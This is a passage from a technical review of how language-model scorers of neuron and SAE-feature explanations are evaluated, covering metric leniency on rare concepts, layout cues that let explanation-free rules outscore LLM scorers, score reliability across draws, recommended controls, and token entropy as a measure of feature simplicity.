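| Passes both tests | Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (IoU), area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) |
| Too lenient on broad explanations | Specificity alone, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation with top-and-random sampling |
| Too lenient on narrow explanations | Sensitivity alone, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, difference in mean activation |
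| Poor at both | Accuracy, Spearman (rank) correlation, Spearman correlation with top-and-random sampling |
| Depends on the settings | Weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse AUPRC |

(IoU divides the number of inputs where the unit is active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true. The "inverse" metrics swap the roles of the activations and the labels.)

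Balanced accuracy and AUC, the usual formulas for detection, are too lenient on broad explanations. The usual simulation score uses the Pearson correlation, the best metric in the study, but it is also too lenient because of how the inputs are sampled. On simulated units with a concept frequency of 0.1%, close to that of Arabic script, adding labels always lowered the ordinary correlation. When the team calculated the correlation from 25 top-activating inputs and 25 random ones, adding labels lowered it in only 2.7% of cases. They point out that oversampling strong activations is fine if the calculation corrects for it. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 by drawing half of their passages from across the feature's range of activations and weighting the results to compensate.

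Most of the failures occur because the concept is rare. When a concept is present in at least a tenth of the inputs, nearly all the metrics detect extra labels. More metrics also passed on a set of bird photographs in which every concept appears in at least 5% of the images. Many SAE latents are active on far less than 1% of tokens, the range where these metrics are weakest.

Random extra labels imitate a broad explanation only crudely, because people who get a concept wrong usually choose a related one. The team repeated the extra-labels test on 1,000 image classes, replacing each class with the next broader category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. They describe the results as essentially identical, which is true of the metrics that pass. But balanced accuracy fell for 65% of the units, up from none, and correlation with top-and-random sampling fell for 70%, up from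 47%. This is probably because many WordNet categories are much more than twice the size of the class they replace, which makes the mistakes easier to catch. The random version may therefore exaggerate how often balanced accuracy would miss a broad explanation in practice.

Passing doesn't guarantee that a metric is good either. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the averages, so adding a constant to every activation changes it. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to all the activations of one set of units, cosine similarity went from one of the best metrics for finding the right explanation to nearly useless. This is more of a worry for neurons than for SAE latents, because SAE latents are inactive on most tokens.

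### Picking out the right explanation

Their other experiment is closer to the six-step procedure. They took units whose right explanation is known, scored every unit against every explanation in a pool, and checked whether the right pairs scored higher than the wrong ones. They summarized the result with a measure they call meta-AUPRC. To calculate it, they sorted all the pairs from highest to lowest score. For each right pair, they found the share of pairs from the top of the list down to that one that were right, then averaged these shares.

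Ranked together, the explanations of features A and B from earlier score 0.9 (right), 0.6 (wrong), 0.5 (right) and 0.2 (wrong). Counting down the ranking to each right explanation, the shares that are right are 1/1 and 2/3. Their average gives a meta-AUPRC of 0.83, even though the right explanation scored higher for each feature. A high meta-AUPRC therefore requires scores that are comparable between features as well as correctly ordered within each one, but it is not the probability that an explanation is right.

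The first column of results below is the average over all ten of the team's set-ups. The other columns show three of them.

| Metric | Average | 1,000 image classes | With broader categories added | Common tokens, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Specificity alone | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
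| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Spearman correlation does badly because it replaces values with ranks. On most inputs, the concept is absent and the unit is nearly inactive, so the score depends largely on the order of those tiny activations, and that order means very little.

The second and third columns of results are the most useful for designing a test of a scorer. With 1,000 separate image classes, every metric except Spearman correlation looks perfect, because all the wrong explanations are unrelated to the right one. When the team added 400 broader categories to both the units and the explanations, the score for specificity used alone dropped from 1.00 to 0.08, and balanced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.75. A test with only unrelated explanations would not have revealed these failures. The GPT-2 column has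 the same limitation. Balanced accuracy scores 0.98 there because the wrong explanations are just other tokens.

The team also replaced the dataset's labels for the 1,400 units in the third column with labels from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. This lowered the meta-AUPRC for correlation from 0.94 to 0.70. None of the ten set-ups used a language model as the scorer, so these results are mainly about metrics.

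The units also differ from the features people most want explained. Most are output units, whose meanings are assigned in advance, whereas nobody decides what an SAE latent will respond to. An image classifier has one output unit for each class, and GPT-2 has one for each token, whose activation is the probability that the token comes next. The team used GPT-2's output units for the 500 most common tokens, which are a bit like single-token latents but concern the next token instead of the current one. The remaining units were trained to detect labelled concepts such as a bird's wing color.

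The missing- and extra-labels tests included 2,560 hidden neurons from two image models. Nobody knew these neurons' true meaning, so the team treated the best-matching label as correct. They warn that output units may differ systematically from hidden ones and advise against relying too strongly on the meta-AUPRC results, so correlation may not have the same lead over F1 on SAE latents. The problem with rare concepts is safer to generalize because it follows from the formulas and would be the same for any unit.

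### What GPT-4's highest scores were worth

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) had already found signs of the same problem in real explanations. The team randomly chose 300 of the about 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in the OpenAI project. They treated each explanation as a strict claim that the neuron is active on everything the explanation covers and on nothing else.

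To measure sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each one. To measure specificity, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fit. They checked the data by hand and found that over 95% of the sentences were valid. Most mistakes concerned spelling, so for explanations about spelling and similar properties they used a pattern-matching program instead, which gave a small part of the study a true external check.

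The explanations had an average sensitivity of 0.64, an average specificity of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 score of zero, so GPT-4's explanations clearly captured something about their neurons. Still, about half of the text that activated a typical neuron didn't fit its explanation, even though these explanations were among the best-scoring 0.6%. Sensitivity was higher for explanations about the form of a word (0.78) than for the rest (0.62), so explanations that are easy to check may not be representative of explanations in general.

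Some of the mistakes had a pattern. One neuron's explanation was "days of the week", but it was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and inactive on days that didn't follow "on". Another neuron's explanation said it responded to small or minor changes, but it responded about as strongly to big ones. In at least six of 100 explanations the team inspected, the neuron was also active on the opposite of what the explanation described.

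Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between GPT-4's score and the F1 score was −0.1. All of these neurons had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation over such a narrow range is usually weak. The result shows that a score of 0.95 was no better than 0.85, but not whether 0.85 was better than 0.2. The team also counted any activation above zero, whereas GPT-4's score gives more weight to strong activations, so weak activations probably account for some of the gap between the two measures.

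OpenAI's score used five top-activating passages and five random ones. The paper gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". This explanation gets a perfect score unless one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%. Oikarinen and colleagues later cited this study and attributed the low F1 scores to top-and-random sampling.

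The team also tested whether the model uses the neurons as described, with the same kind of swap as in RAVEL. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, they ranked a layer's neurons by GPT-4's scores for the relevant explanations and swapped the activations of the highest-ranked ones. In one task, GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is". If the swapped neurons carry the location, replacing their activations with those from the same sentence about another country should change the answer to that country's capital.

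On most tasks, choosing which neurons to swap by their GPT-4 explanations worked about as well as choosing at random. Numbers were the exception, but even there, choosing the neurons whose activations best matched the concept worked much better. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect, so the layer contained the information, but GPT-4's explanations were poor guides to which neurons held it. The team never found a task in which swapping a single neuron was enough.

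These results are for explanations produced in 2023 of single neurons in a 2019 model, and the paper suggests that single neurons are the wrong thing to explain. Later causal tests of SAE latents gave mixed results, which were better for single-token latents than for the translation features described earlier.

### Have language-model scorers been tested on anchors?

No published study appears to have used a language model to score reference explanations of the script, base64, DNA or single-token anchors. Several studies come close. Bricken and colleagues had Claude explain features from the same SAE and predict their activations on 540 tokens each, but they reported the scores only for the features as a group. The study of 540 language features in Llama 3.2 1B used both detection and fuzzing, but a model had written the explanations, so a low score could result from a poor explanation rather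 than a poor scorer.

Chen compared rival explanations of the same feature, which is the right format. Using 105 explanations from Neuronpedia for 49 features in GPT-2 small, Chen checked whether the same explanation ranked first on two different sets of passages. But nobody had established which explanations were right, so agreement would show that the scorer is consistent, not that it is correct.

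Comparing scorers with each other has the same limitation. Across 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, and only 0.44 between detection and simulation. Detection and simulation often disagree about which explanations are good, and it is hard to tell which scorer is more accurate without testing both on features whose meaning is known.

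The missing experiment would be cheap. It would pair each of 50 anchors with its own three explanations and the reference explanations of the other 49, making 2,600 pairs. At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated, scoring every pair on 100 passages would cost about $15 by detection and $94 by simulation.

Random variation is a bigger obstacle. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features, on a scale where 1 means a feature gets the same score every time. They tested SAEs on two models, varying one part of the pipeline at a time.

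| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating passages | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

A feature's simulation score on one sample of passages barely predicted its score on a new sample. Across four collections of text, the mean simulation score for the smaller model stayed between 0.57 and 0.71, although the features with the highest scores kept changing. A scorer could therefore look well calibrated on average even if its score for any one feature was mostly due to chance.

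Van der Ben and colleagues stress that they tested whether scores are consistent, not whether they are right. They also compared different features, whereas a test on anchors mostly compares explanations of the same feature. If every explanation is scored on the same passages, the choice of passages should affect them all similarly, so the ranking may be steadier than the scores. Repeating the test on several draws would still be sensible. The fuzzing results in the second row are more worrying, because a scorer can't reliably rank explanations by their meaning if a paraphrase changes the score that much. Writing each reference in two or three ways would show how often the wording alone changes which explanation scores highest.

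The number of anchors limits what even a perfect result can establish. If a scorer ranks the reference first for all of 20 anchors, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for similar features is still about 14%. With 100 anchors and no failures, the limit is about 3%. Both limits hold only if the anchors are independent, so 100 single-token latents from the first layer of one model would provide much less evidence.

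## Showing that the explanation earned the score

A scorer can do well on an anchor without using the explanation, because the layout of the test items often reveals the answers. For example, if every activating passage has its strongest token in the middle, a scorer could predict much of the feature's activity from token position alone, whether the feature responds to Arabic script, the word "short" or cities in France.

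Chen tested explanation-free rules on items from four public pipelines. These rules answer from the layout alone, ignoring both the explanation and the words of the passage. Wherever a language model's answers to the same items were available, the best rule beat the model.

### A rule that checks only the middle token

Neuronpedia stores the results of past fuzzing runs. Chen took 500 random GPT-2 small features, which had 1,001 runs in total, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A typical feature has 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones. The activating passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation is on the ninth token, the middle one.

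The rule accepts a passage if its middle token is marked. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, while the language models averaged 0.838.

This comparison relies on reconstructed marks, because Neuronpedia kept the text, the activations and the verdicts but not the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's public code, inferring which version had produced the runs. That code restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks on non-activating passages always fall in the same places, almost never in the middle. If the places are drawn at random instead, the rule's expected balanced accuracy is 0.880, still above 0.838, but the rule scores higher than the language model on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, a margin that chance could explain.

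The number of marks reveals the answer almost as well, wherever the marks fall. A rule that uses only this number scored 0.969. Chen found an average of 3.6 marks on non-activating passages and 1.9 on activating ones, although both should have the same proportion of tokens highlighted according to the description of Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* score. The code counts every active token to set the number of marks for a non-activating passage, but in an activating passage it marks only tokens with at least 30% of the highest activation.

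This cue could raise a scorer's accuracy even if the scorer doesn't count the marks. In the fuzzing prompt that van der Ben and colleagues used, a passage is correct only if every marked token fits the explanation, so each extra mark is another chance to reject. A scorer that ignored the explanation and rejected each marked token with 20% probability would accept about 65% of passages with 1.9 marks and 45% of those with 3.6, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.60.

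### The cue changes from one pipeline to the next

The table shows the best-documented rule for each set of items. The OpenAI row gives correlations, and the others give balanced accuracy.

| Test items | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Accept if the middle token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Accept if the number of marks differs from the usual number on non-activating passages | 0.981 | 0.794 |
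| delphi, default settings | Accept if the 25th token is unmarked | 0.978 | – |
| OpenAI's 2023 simulation data | Predict activity throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The Gemma passages are 127 tokens long and the strongest token can be anywhere in them, so the middle-token rule scored only 0.552. But the non-activating passages had 19.9 marks on average, compared with 9.2 for the activating ones. This result comes from just 27 runs on 12 features.

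The current version of delphi doesn't center its passages by default, but it marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in every non-activating passage. Only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there. Centering the passages doesn't solve the problem, because a second fixed mark then reveals whether a passage is activating, and a rule based on that mark scored 0.994. Delphi also reuses its random seed when it chooses passages, so the explainer had already been shown 10 of the 50 activating test passages for each feature. That doesn't matter for an anchor with a reference explanation written by a person, but it would inflate the score of any explanation written by the model.

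OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating passages first, followed by the random ones. Chen thought of the rule for these files after seeing the data. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it couldn't use this cue. The result is still informative because a crude guess about which passages are active, with no prediction about individual tokens, beat GPT-4. Giving every token its passage's true average activation would have scored 0.288.

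SAEBench also centers its passages, but it uses detection, so there are no marks that a rule could use. Its weakness is simpler, in that most of its test passages are random. Karvonen and colleagues test each latent on 14 passages, of which 10 are random, two have top activations, and two are sampled in proportion to their activation. If the random passages are all inactive and the score is the plain share of correct answers, a scorer that rejects everything gets 10 out of 14, or 71%. With balanced accuracy, it would get 50%.

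### Why single-token anchors are exposed

Single-token latents, the cheapest anchors to check, may be the most vulnerable to the middle-token cue. For a simulation score, Chen derives how well a rule does if it predicts activity on the middle token of every passage and nowhere else. If the feature is never active away from the middle, the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

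Here π is the share of tokens in the middle of a passage, and κ is the standard deviation of the activations on those tokens divided by their mean. If every middle token is equally active, κ is 0 and the rule scores a perfect 1.

If a latent is always equally active on "short" and inactive on everything else, and it is scored on 20 activating and five non-activating passages of 17 tokens, then π is 1/17, κ is 0.5, and the rule scores 0.89. A simulator that scored 0.85 on this anchor would have done worse than a rule that uses no information about what the latent responds to, even though 0.85 would look excellent. The rule averaged 0.73 on the 500 random features.

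A script feature has the opposite weakness. If it is equally active on all 17 tokens of each activating passage, the middle-token rule is useless, but knowing which passages are activating is enough for a perfect score.

| Rule | "Short" latent | Script feature |
|---|---|---|
| Predict activity on every middle token | 0.89 | 0 |
| Predict activity on every token of the activating passages | 0.11 | 1 |

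A set of anchors should therefore include both kinds, and the researcher should compare the scorer with the best rule for each kind separately. An average over all the anchors could hide the problem.

Fuzzing has the same problem. If the "short" latent is active on exactly one token in each activating passage, Neuronpedia's code puts one mark on each non-activating passage. Even if that mark is placed at random, it lands in the middle only one time in 17, so the middle-token rule has a balanced accuracy of (1 + 16/17)/2 = 0.97, compared with 0.88 for features in general. If "short" occurs twice in even one activating passage, the average number of active tokens rises above one and the code rounds it up to two. Every non-activating passage then gets two marks while nearly all the activating ones have one, so a scorer can tell most of them apart by counting marks instead.

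Chen's rules ignore the words, so they don't cover another risk. Many pipelines show the scorer several passages at once. If three out of five contain "short", a scorer could guess that those are the activating ones, whatever the explanation. Showing one passage at a time would prevent this.

### Did the scorers use the cues?

Chen found little sign that the three language models used as scorers followed the middle-token cue. The best evidence comes from items where the cue and the correct answer disagree, but the first 50 features had only 16 of these for each model. In 11 of them, the passage was activating but its middle token was unmarked, and each model accepted nine or ten. In the other five, the passage was non-activating but its middle token was marked, and the models rejected all five. A scorer that ignored the cue would respond this way, though 16 items are too few to rule out a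 weaker influence.

The evidence on the number of marks is less clear. Features on which the counting rule did well also tended to get higher scores from the language models, with rank correlations of about 0.3. The models may have benefited from the cue, or these features may be easier to recognize.

Chen also did not show that the cues change which features score highest. Chen tested this with Jev, a commercial scorer whose design and training data are secret. Across 49 features, Jev's scores on centered passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on passages without the position cue, and only 0.51 with the scores of the middle-token rule. But when Chen tried the test on made-up rankings, it reliably detected a distortion only once the layout contributed about 60–70% of the mix, so it could have missed a smaller distortion in Jev's scores.

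A scorer trained on such items has much more opportunity to learn the cues than an ordinary language model given a prompt. Chen trained a small text encoder on Neuronpedia's centered passages to predict which tokens are active. It scored 0.526 on new features. The same encoder trained without any explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On passages without the position cue, the version with explanations fell to 0.193, but those passages were also longer and included more random text, so the cue may not account for the whole drop.

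The results for the rules don't depend on whether a scorer follows them. If a rule that doesn't use the explanation can score 0.98, a score of 0.84 on the same items is no evidence that the scorer used it.

### The same feature on another draw

Removing the cues doesn't make a score repeatable. Van der Ben and colleagues tested reliability on SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, typically using about 250 features per experiment. They compared four collections of text, five random draws of activating passages, and two explaining models. They also compared each explanation with three paraphrases of it.

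Their measure of lasting differences between features is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a feature}}}$$

They treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. As reported in the previous section, simulation and detection scores held up well when only the wording changed but poorly when the passages changed. The results for the other two changes follow, with Pythia first.

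| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 and 0.16 | 0.15 and 0.41 | 0.08 and 0.02 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 and 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.30 and 0.13 |

A low value in the first row isn't necessarily the scorer's fault, because a feature may do different things in different collections of text. The four collections were the Pile (a large mixture of text on which both SAEs were trained), the web collection C4, Wikipedia and computer code. One Pythia feature got explanations about bacteria and disease on the first three, but one about computer viruses on the code. A scorer that gave such a feature the same score everywhere could be missing this difference. An anchor for Base64 could also score differently across collections, since Base64 is common in some and nearly absent from others. A calibration therefore applies to the kind of text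 used for it.

Van der Ben and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because the results were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. They say that the ten features with the highest simulation scores overlapped only 0.68 times as much as chance would predict. But their table gives the same figure as the average over all pairs of collections on Pythia, so the evidence for this particular pair may be weaker than it seems.

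An explanation's score should stay about the same when new passages are drawn from the same collection. One Pythia feature got almost the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, on all five draws. But its simulation score was 0.73 on one draw and −0.18 on another, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the passages, not the explanation, caused the difference in simulation scores.

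The averages over all features moved too.

| Mean simulation score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

If luck affected each feature independently, its effects would mostly cancel out in averages over 150 or more features. The pattern is also nearly the same for two unrelated models. So something in each draw probably affected all the features together, such as the order of the passages or how strongly the chosen passages activate the feature. Van der Ben and colleagues don't identify a cause. The spread of the scores suggests that these shared shifts account for roughly 40% of the variation on Pythia. They would invalidate comparisons between scores from different draws.

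The rest of the variation is also a problem, because it changes the order of the features rather than shifting them all equally. The top ten features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another no more than chance would predict.

The fuzzing results may reflect this set-up more than fuzzing in general. The average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing, so there was little signal for a repeat to reproduce. The stored fuzzing runs that Chen examined had much higher scores, though the layout of those items could have raised them.

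We can't calibrate explanation scores using a single score from one draw of passages. If a reference explanation scores 0.73, the scorer could be good or the passages could be lucky, and we can only tell which by scoring the explanation on another draw.

### Controls

Someone calibrating a scorer on anchors should run four controls, in this order. The first takes almost no work, and each of the others can catch a problem that the earlier ones miss.

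**Shuffled explanations.** The researcher gives the scorer the same passages with another anchor's explanation. If the score is well above chance (0.5 for balanced accuracy, 0 for correlation), the calibration is disqualified, because the scorer must be getting the answers from something other than the explanation. The calibration is also disqualified unless the reference explanation beats the shuffled one on nearly every anchor. The two explanations shouldn't overlap, as "cities in France" and "cities in Europe" do, because the shuffled one would then deserve a high score.

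This control has a good record with scorers that work. *CoSy* (2024), a method for evaluating explanations of neurons in image models, gave consistently high scores to the true labels of 50 output neurons and low scores to random ones. Surprisal scoring, a less common method from Paulo and colleagues, has a similar comparison built in. It measures how much better a language model predicts a passage when given the explanation than when given a fixed stand-in. (Randomizing the model instead of the explanation, as in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), tests something else.)

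A scorer can pass the shuffled-explanation test by reading the explanation and still benefit from the layout. Suppose it accepts a passage only if the topic fits and the middle token is marked. With a shuffled explanation the topic never fits, so the scorer rejects everything and falls to chance, even though the layout raised its score with the real explanation. Chen's small encoder kept only 31% of its score with shuffled explanations, but the version trained without explanations reached 83%.

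A scorer can also use the topic and ignore the details. In July 2024, EleutherAI reported that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples", which were activating passages with random inactive tokens marked, so the topic was right and only the marks were wrong. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses a stricter control than shuffling. For each of 80 artificial features, it compares the correct explanation with one that names the same trigger but swaps the conditions for strong and medium activation. The paper's own method scored the correct version higher for all 80 features. Methods based on yes-or-no judgments or fuzzing did so for at most 22, which isn't surprising, since both versions describe the feature as active in the same cases. A researcher whose reference explanations mention activation strength would need this test as well.

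The researcher should compare the scorer with the **best explanation-free rule on the same items**, choosing the candidate rules before looking at the results. These should include at least the middle token, the number of marks, the order of the passages and a rule that always gives the same answer. If the scorer doesn't beat the best of them, the calibration is void, though the scorer may still be good. Chen ran an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a simulator on centered passages, where it scored 0.386 and the middle-token rule scored 0.720. Once the position cue was gone, the same model turned out to be using the explanations.

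For simulation, it also helps to subtract each passage's average from both the real and the predicted activations before calculating the correlation. The correlation then measures whether the scorer picked the right tokens within a passage, so knowing which passages are activating no longer raises the score. A script feature that is active on whole passages would have almost no variation left, so its test passages should switch from one script to another partway through.

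**Passages cut at random offsets.** Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text so that the strongest token could fall anywhere in the window, and added an equal number of random windows. The middle-token rule's score dropped to 0.003, and the best single position for all features, chosen afterwards, scored only 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, and the real explanation scored higher for 41 of 49 features. This is the study's best evidence that an ordinary language model uses the explanation, though 0.194 is a low score. It is also not much better than the 0.171 from choosing the best position separately for each feature, although that choice requires knowing the true activations.

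If the reference explanation no longer beats the shuffled and wrong ones on such windows, the calibration fails. If it still beats them but scores lower than before, the ranking holds, and the researcher should replace the old score with the new one.

Chen's first attempt at cutting the windows put too many peaks near the ends, so it helps to plot the peak positions before scoring. Joining several centered passages doesn't work, because each peak is still in the middle of its piece. GPT-2 small also needs the special token that marks the start of a text. Without it, the first ordinary token took up most of the SAE's activation, and the recalculated activations typically had a correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when the token was included.

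EleutherAI checked whether single-token features depend on context by putting the token among 19 random ones and running this scrambled text through the SAE. If the token's position were random each time, such texts could be an easy source of test items for single-token anchors, with no position cue. They look nothing like normal text, though, so they should only supplement natural passages.

Random offsets don't solve the problem with the marks in fuzzing. To solve it, Chen proposes copying the pattern of marks from a randomly chosen activating passage onto each non-activating one. A rule that reads only the marks would then accept both kinds of passage equally often, so its expected balanced accuracy would be exactly 0.5. Nobody has yet built and scored items this way.

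The researcher repeats the whole comparison on new passages, scoring every explanation on the same passages within each draw. The calibration fails if the top-scoring explanation keeps changing, or if the reference's average lead is small compared with how much the lead varies between draws. Chen's results suggest that ten windows per feature are too few for close comparisons. When Jev chose between existing explanations of the same feature, two halves of one set of windows gave different best explanations for 25–31% of features.

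Van der Ben and colleagues recommend a minimum ICC of 0.5, but that threshold doesn't suit anchors. If 20 clean anchors all score between 0.95 and 0.99, their scores differ so little that the ICC can be low even though the scorer is excellent. The stability of the reference's lead is a better measure.

The ICC is useful for estimating how many draws a score needs. If one draw has reliability ρ, the average of k draws has

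$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The detection reliabilities given earlier were 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus, so reaching 0.75 would take averaging about 14 draws for Pythia and 40 for Apertus. The reliability estimates for simulation were slightly below zero, so averaging more draws of the same kind wouldn't help, and the researcher would have to find out why the scores changed between draws.

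## Measuring how simple a feature is

Controls like these can show that a scorer works on a set of anchors, but anchors such as Arabic script or the word "short" are simpler than most features researchers want explained. Before extending a calibration to other features, a researcher needs to measure how much they differ from the anchors. Three measures can help: how many different tokens activate the feature, how long a structured explanation of it has to be, and what kind of pattern triggers it. These measures often give different results because a feature can be simple in one respect and complicated in another.

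### Token entropy

Token entropy measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. The researcher takes a sample of passages, adds up the feature's activation on each token $v$, and divides by the total to get that token's share $p_v$. Then

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Andrylie and colleagues used this formula for languages; here it is applied to tokens. The logarithm is base 2, so entropy is in bits. A feature that is active only on "short" has an entropy of 0 bits. If the activation spreads evenly over eight tokens, each share is 1/8 and the entropy is 8 × (1/8) × 3 = 3 bits. If "short" gets 90% of the activation and ten other tokens get 1% each, the entropy is 0.8 bits.

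The measure comes from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised 2026) by Heap, Lawson and colleagues. They calculated it from the passages they showed to the explaining model, which are the ones that activate a latent most strongly. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses a version that counts the positions where a feature is active and ignores how active it is.

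A feature's entropy can depend heavily on whether tokens are weighted by total activation or by count. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on each of 100 occurrences of "short", and an activation of 1 on 100 other tokens that occur once each. Its entropy is 1.0 bits by total activation, which suggests a single-token feature with some noise, but 4.3 bits by count, which suggests a fairly broad feature.

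### High scores for untrained models

Heap and colleagues needed the measure to interpret an awkward result. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for versions of these models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and scored explanations for 100 latents from each SAE.

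Some versions differ in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. The table shows the fuzzing results for the largest model and the general pattern for entropy.

| Version of the model | What the team changed | Fuzzing score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Well above chance | Rises in later layers |
| Step 0 | Used the weights from before training | Similar to trained | Mostly lower |
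| Randomized, embeddings kept | Replaced all the other weights with random numbers of similar size | Similar to trained | Mostly lower |
| Fully randomized | Replaced the embeddings too | Similar to trained | Mostly lower |
| Control | Kept the trained weights, but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector | Near chance | High throughout |

The control results suggest why random models score so well. A random model still receives the same input vector every time "papers" appears, so the word's later activations resemble each other and an SAE can assign a latent to it. Scores fall sharply when the control removes that regularity.

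Random weights can also preserve sparse structure in the activations. If the activations are a sum of a few active features, $x = Dz$, then multiplying them by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The same few features are active, but their directions change. Heap and colleagues found some evidence in toy models that random networks can also make activations sparser, but they leave open which effect explains their main result.

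Many of the latents they list from random models respond to a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". The scorer is right to give a good explanation of such a latent a high score, because the latent does respond to that word. But this means a high average score can come from simple features that training the language model did not produce. A high average is therefore poor evidence both that the model has learned interesting concepts and that the scorer can grade explanations of them.

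Plotting each latent's entropy against its score separated the models better than the average did. In the randomized models, latents that responded to more tokens generally had lower scores. This trend was weaker in the trained model, which also had some latents with both high entropy and high scores. These latents respond to many different words and still fit their explanations.

Heap and colleagues tested one family of models on one collection of web text, with one explaining model. They claim only that average scores don't show SAEs finding anything extra in trained models, and leave open whether SAEs do. They also call their entropy analysis preliminary and say that entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly.

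According to Heap and colleagues, however, Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores did distinguish their trained one-layer model from the shuffled one, in which only the single-token features made much sense. Model size may explain part of the difference, since random versions of the smallest Pythia model also scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed in larger models. The methods also differed. Bricken and colleagues had Claude predict activations across the whole range, which is harder than judging marked tokens, and they trained their SAE on the model's neurons. Heap and colleagues used the activations that pass from layer to layer, which also carry the embeddings.

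The partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on RAVEL also had explanation scores close to those of fully trained SAEs (0.87 against 0.90). That test is more informative about the SAE than about the model, but it is another reason not to rely on the average.

### What token entropy misses

Entropy alone can't distinguish an abstract feature from a simple one or from noise. An Arabic-script feature has high entropy because it is active on many different tokens, yet it can be checked against a table of character codes. In the Pythia study, the highest entropies came from the control, where most latents have no describable meaning.

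Low entropy doesn't mean a feature is simple, either. The feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" has an entropy close to zero. Bricken and colleagues also found a feature for "the" in mathematical writing. Its entropy would be close to zero too, but a scorer has to recognize mathematics to predict when it activates. One of their SAEs had over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts, and all of them would have about the same token entropy as the single-token anchors.

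*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) uses a measure called nonlocality, which is higher when the influences on a feature's activation are spread over more positions in the passage. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name "Robert" has a median nonlocality of 1.0 bits, while one for references to the timing and order of events has a median of 3.9 bits.

Two features with similar automatic labels differ widely in nonlocality. The one labeled as phrases that signify quality, reliability or suitability has a nonlocality of 1.5 bits, and the one labeled as assurance, quality control and meeting standards has 3.9 bits. Read as ordinary entropies, these values correspond to about three and fifteen equally influential positions. A researcher who judged difficulty from the labels would probably treat the two features as equally hard.

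Low-entropy features do not always get high scores. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared features in GPT-2 that reappear in at least 95% of separately trained SAEs with features that reappear in at most 5%. The rarely reappearing features responded to a narrower range of tokens but had lower detection scores. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for the frequently reappearing features. A substring feature can be easy to check but hard to score, because a program can find a fragment such as "lat" in any word, while a language model that processes text as tokens may easily miss it.

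Andrylie and colleagues found that, among the 540 language features in Llama 3.2 1B, those with lower entropy tended to have higher detection and fuzzing scores, though the correlation was only moderate. They presumably used their entropy over languages, which measures a different kind of specificity.

### The length of a structured explanation

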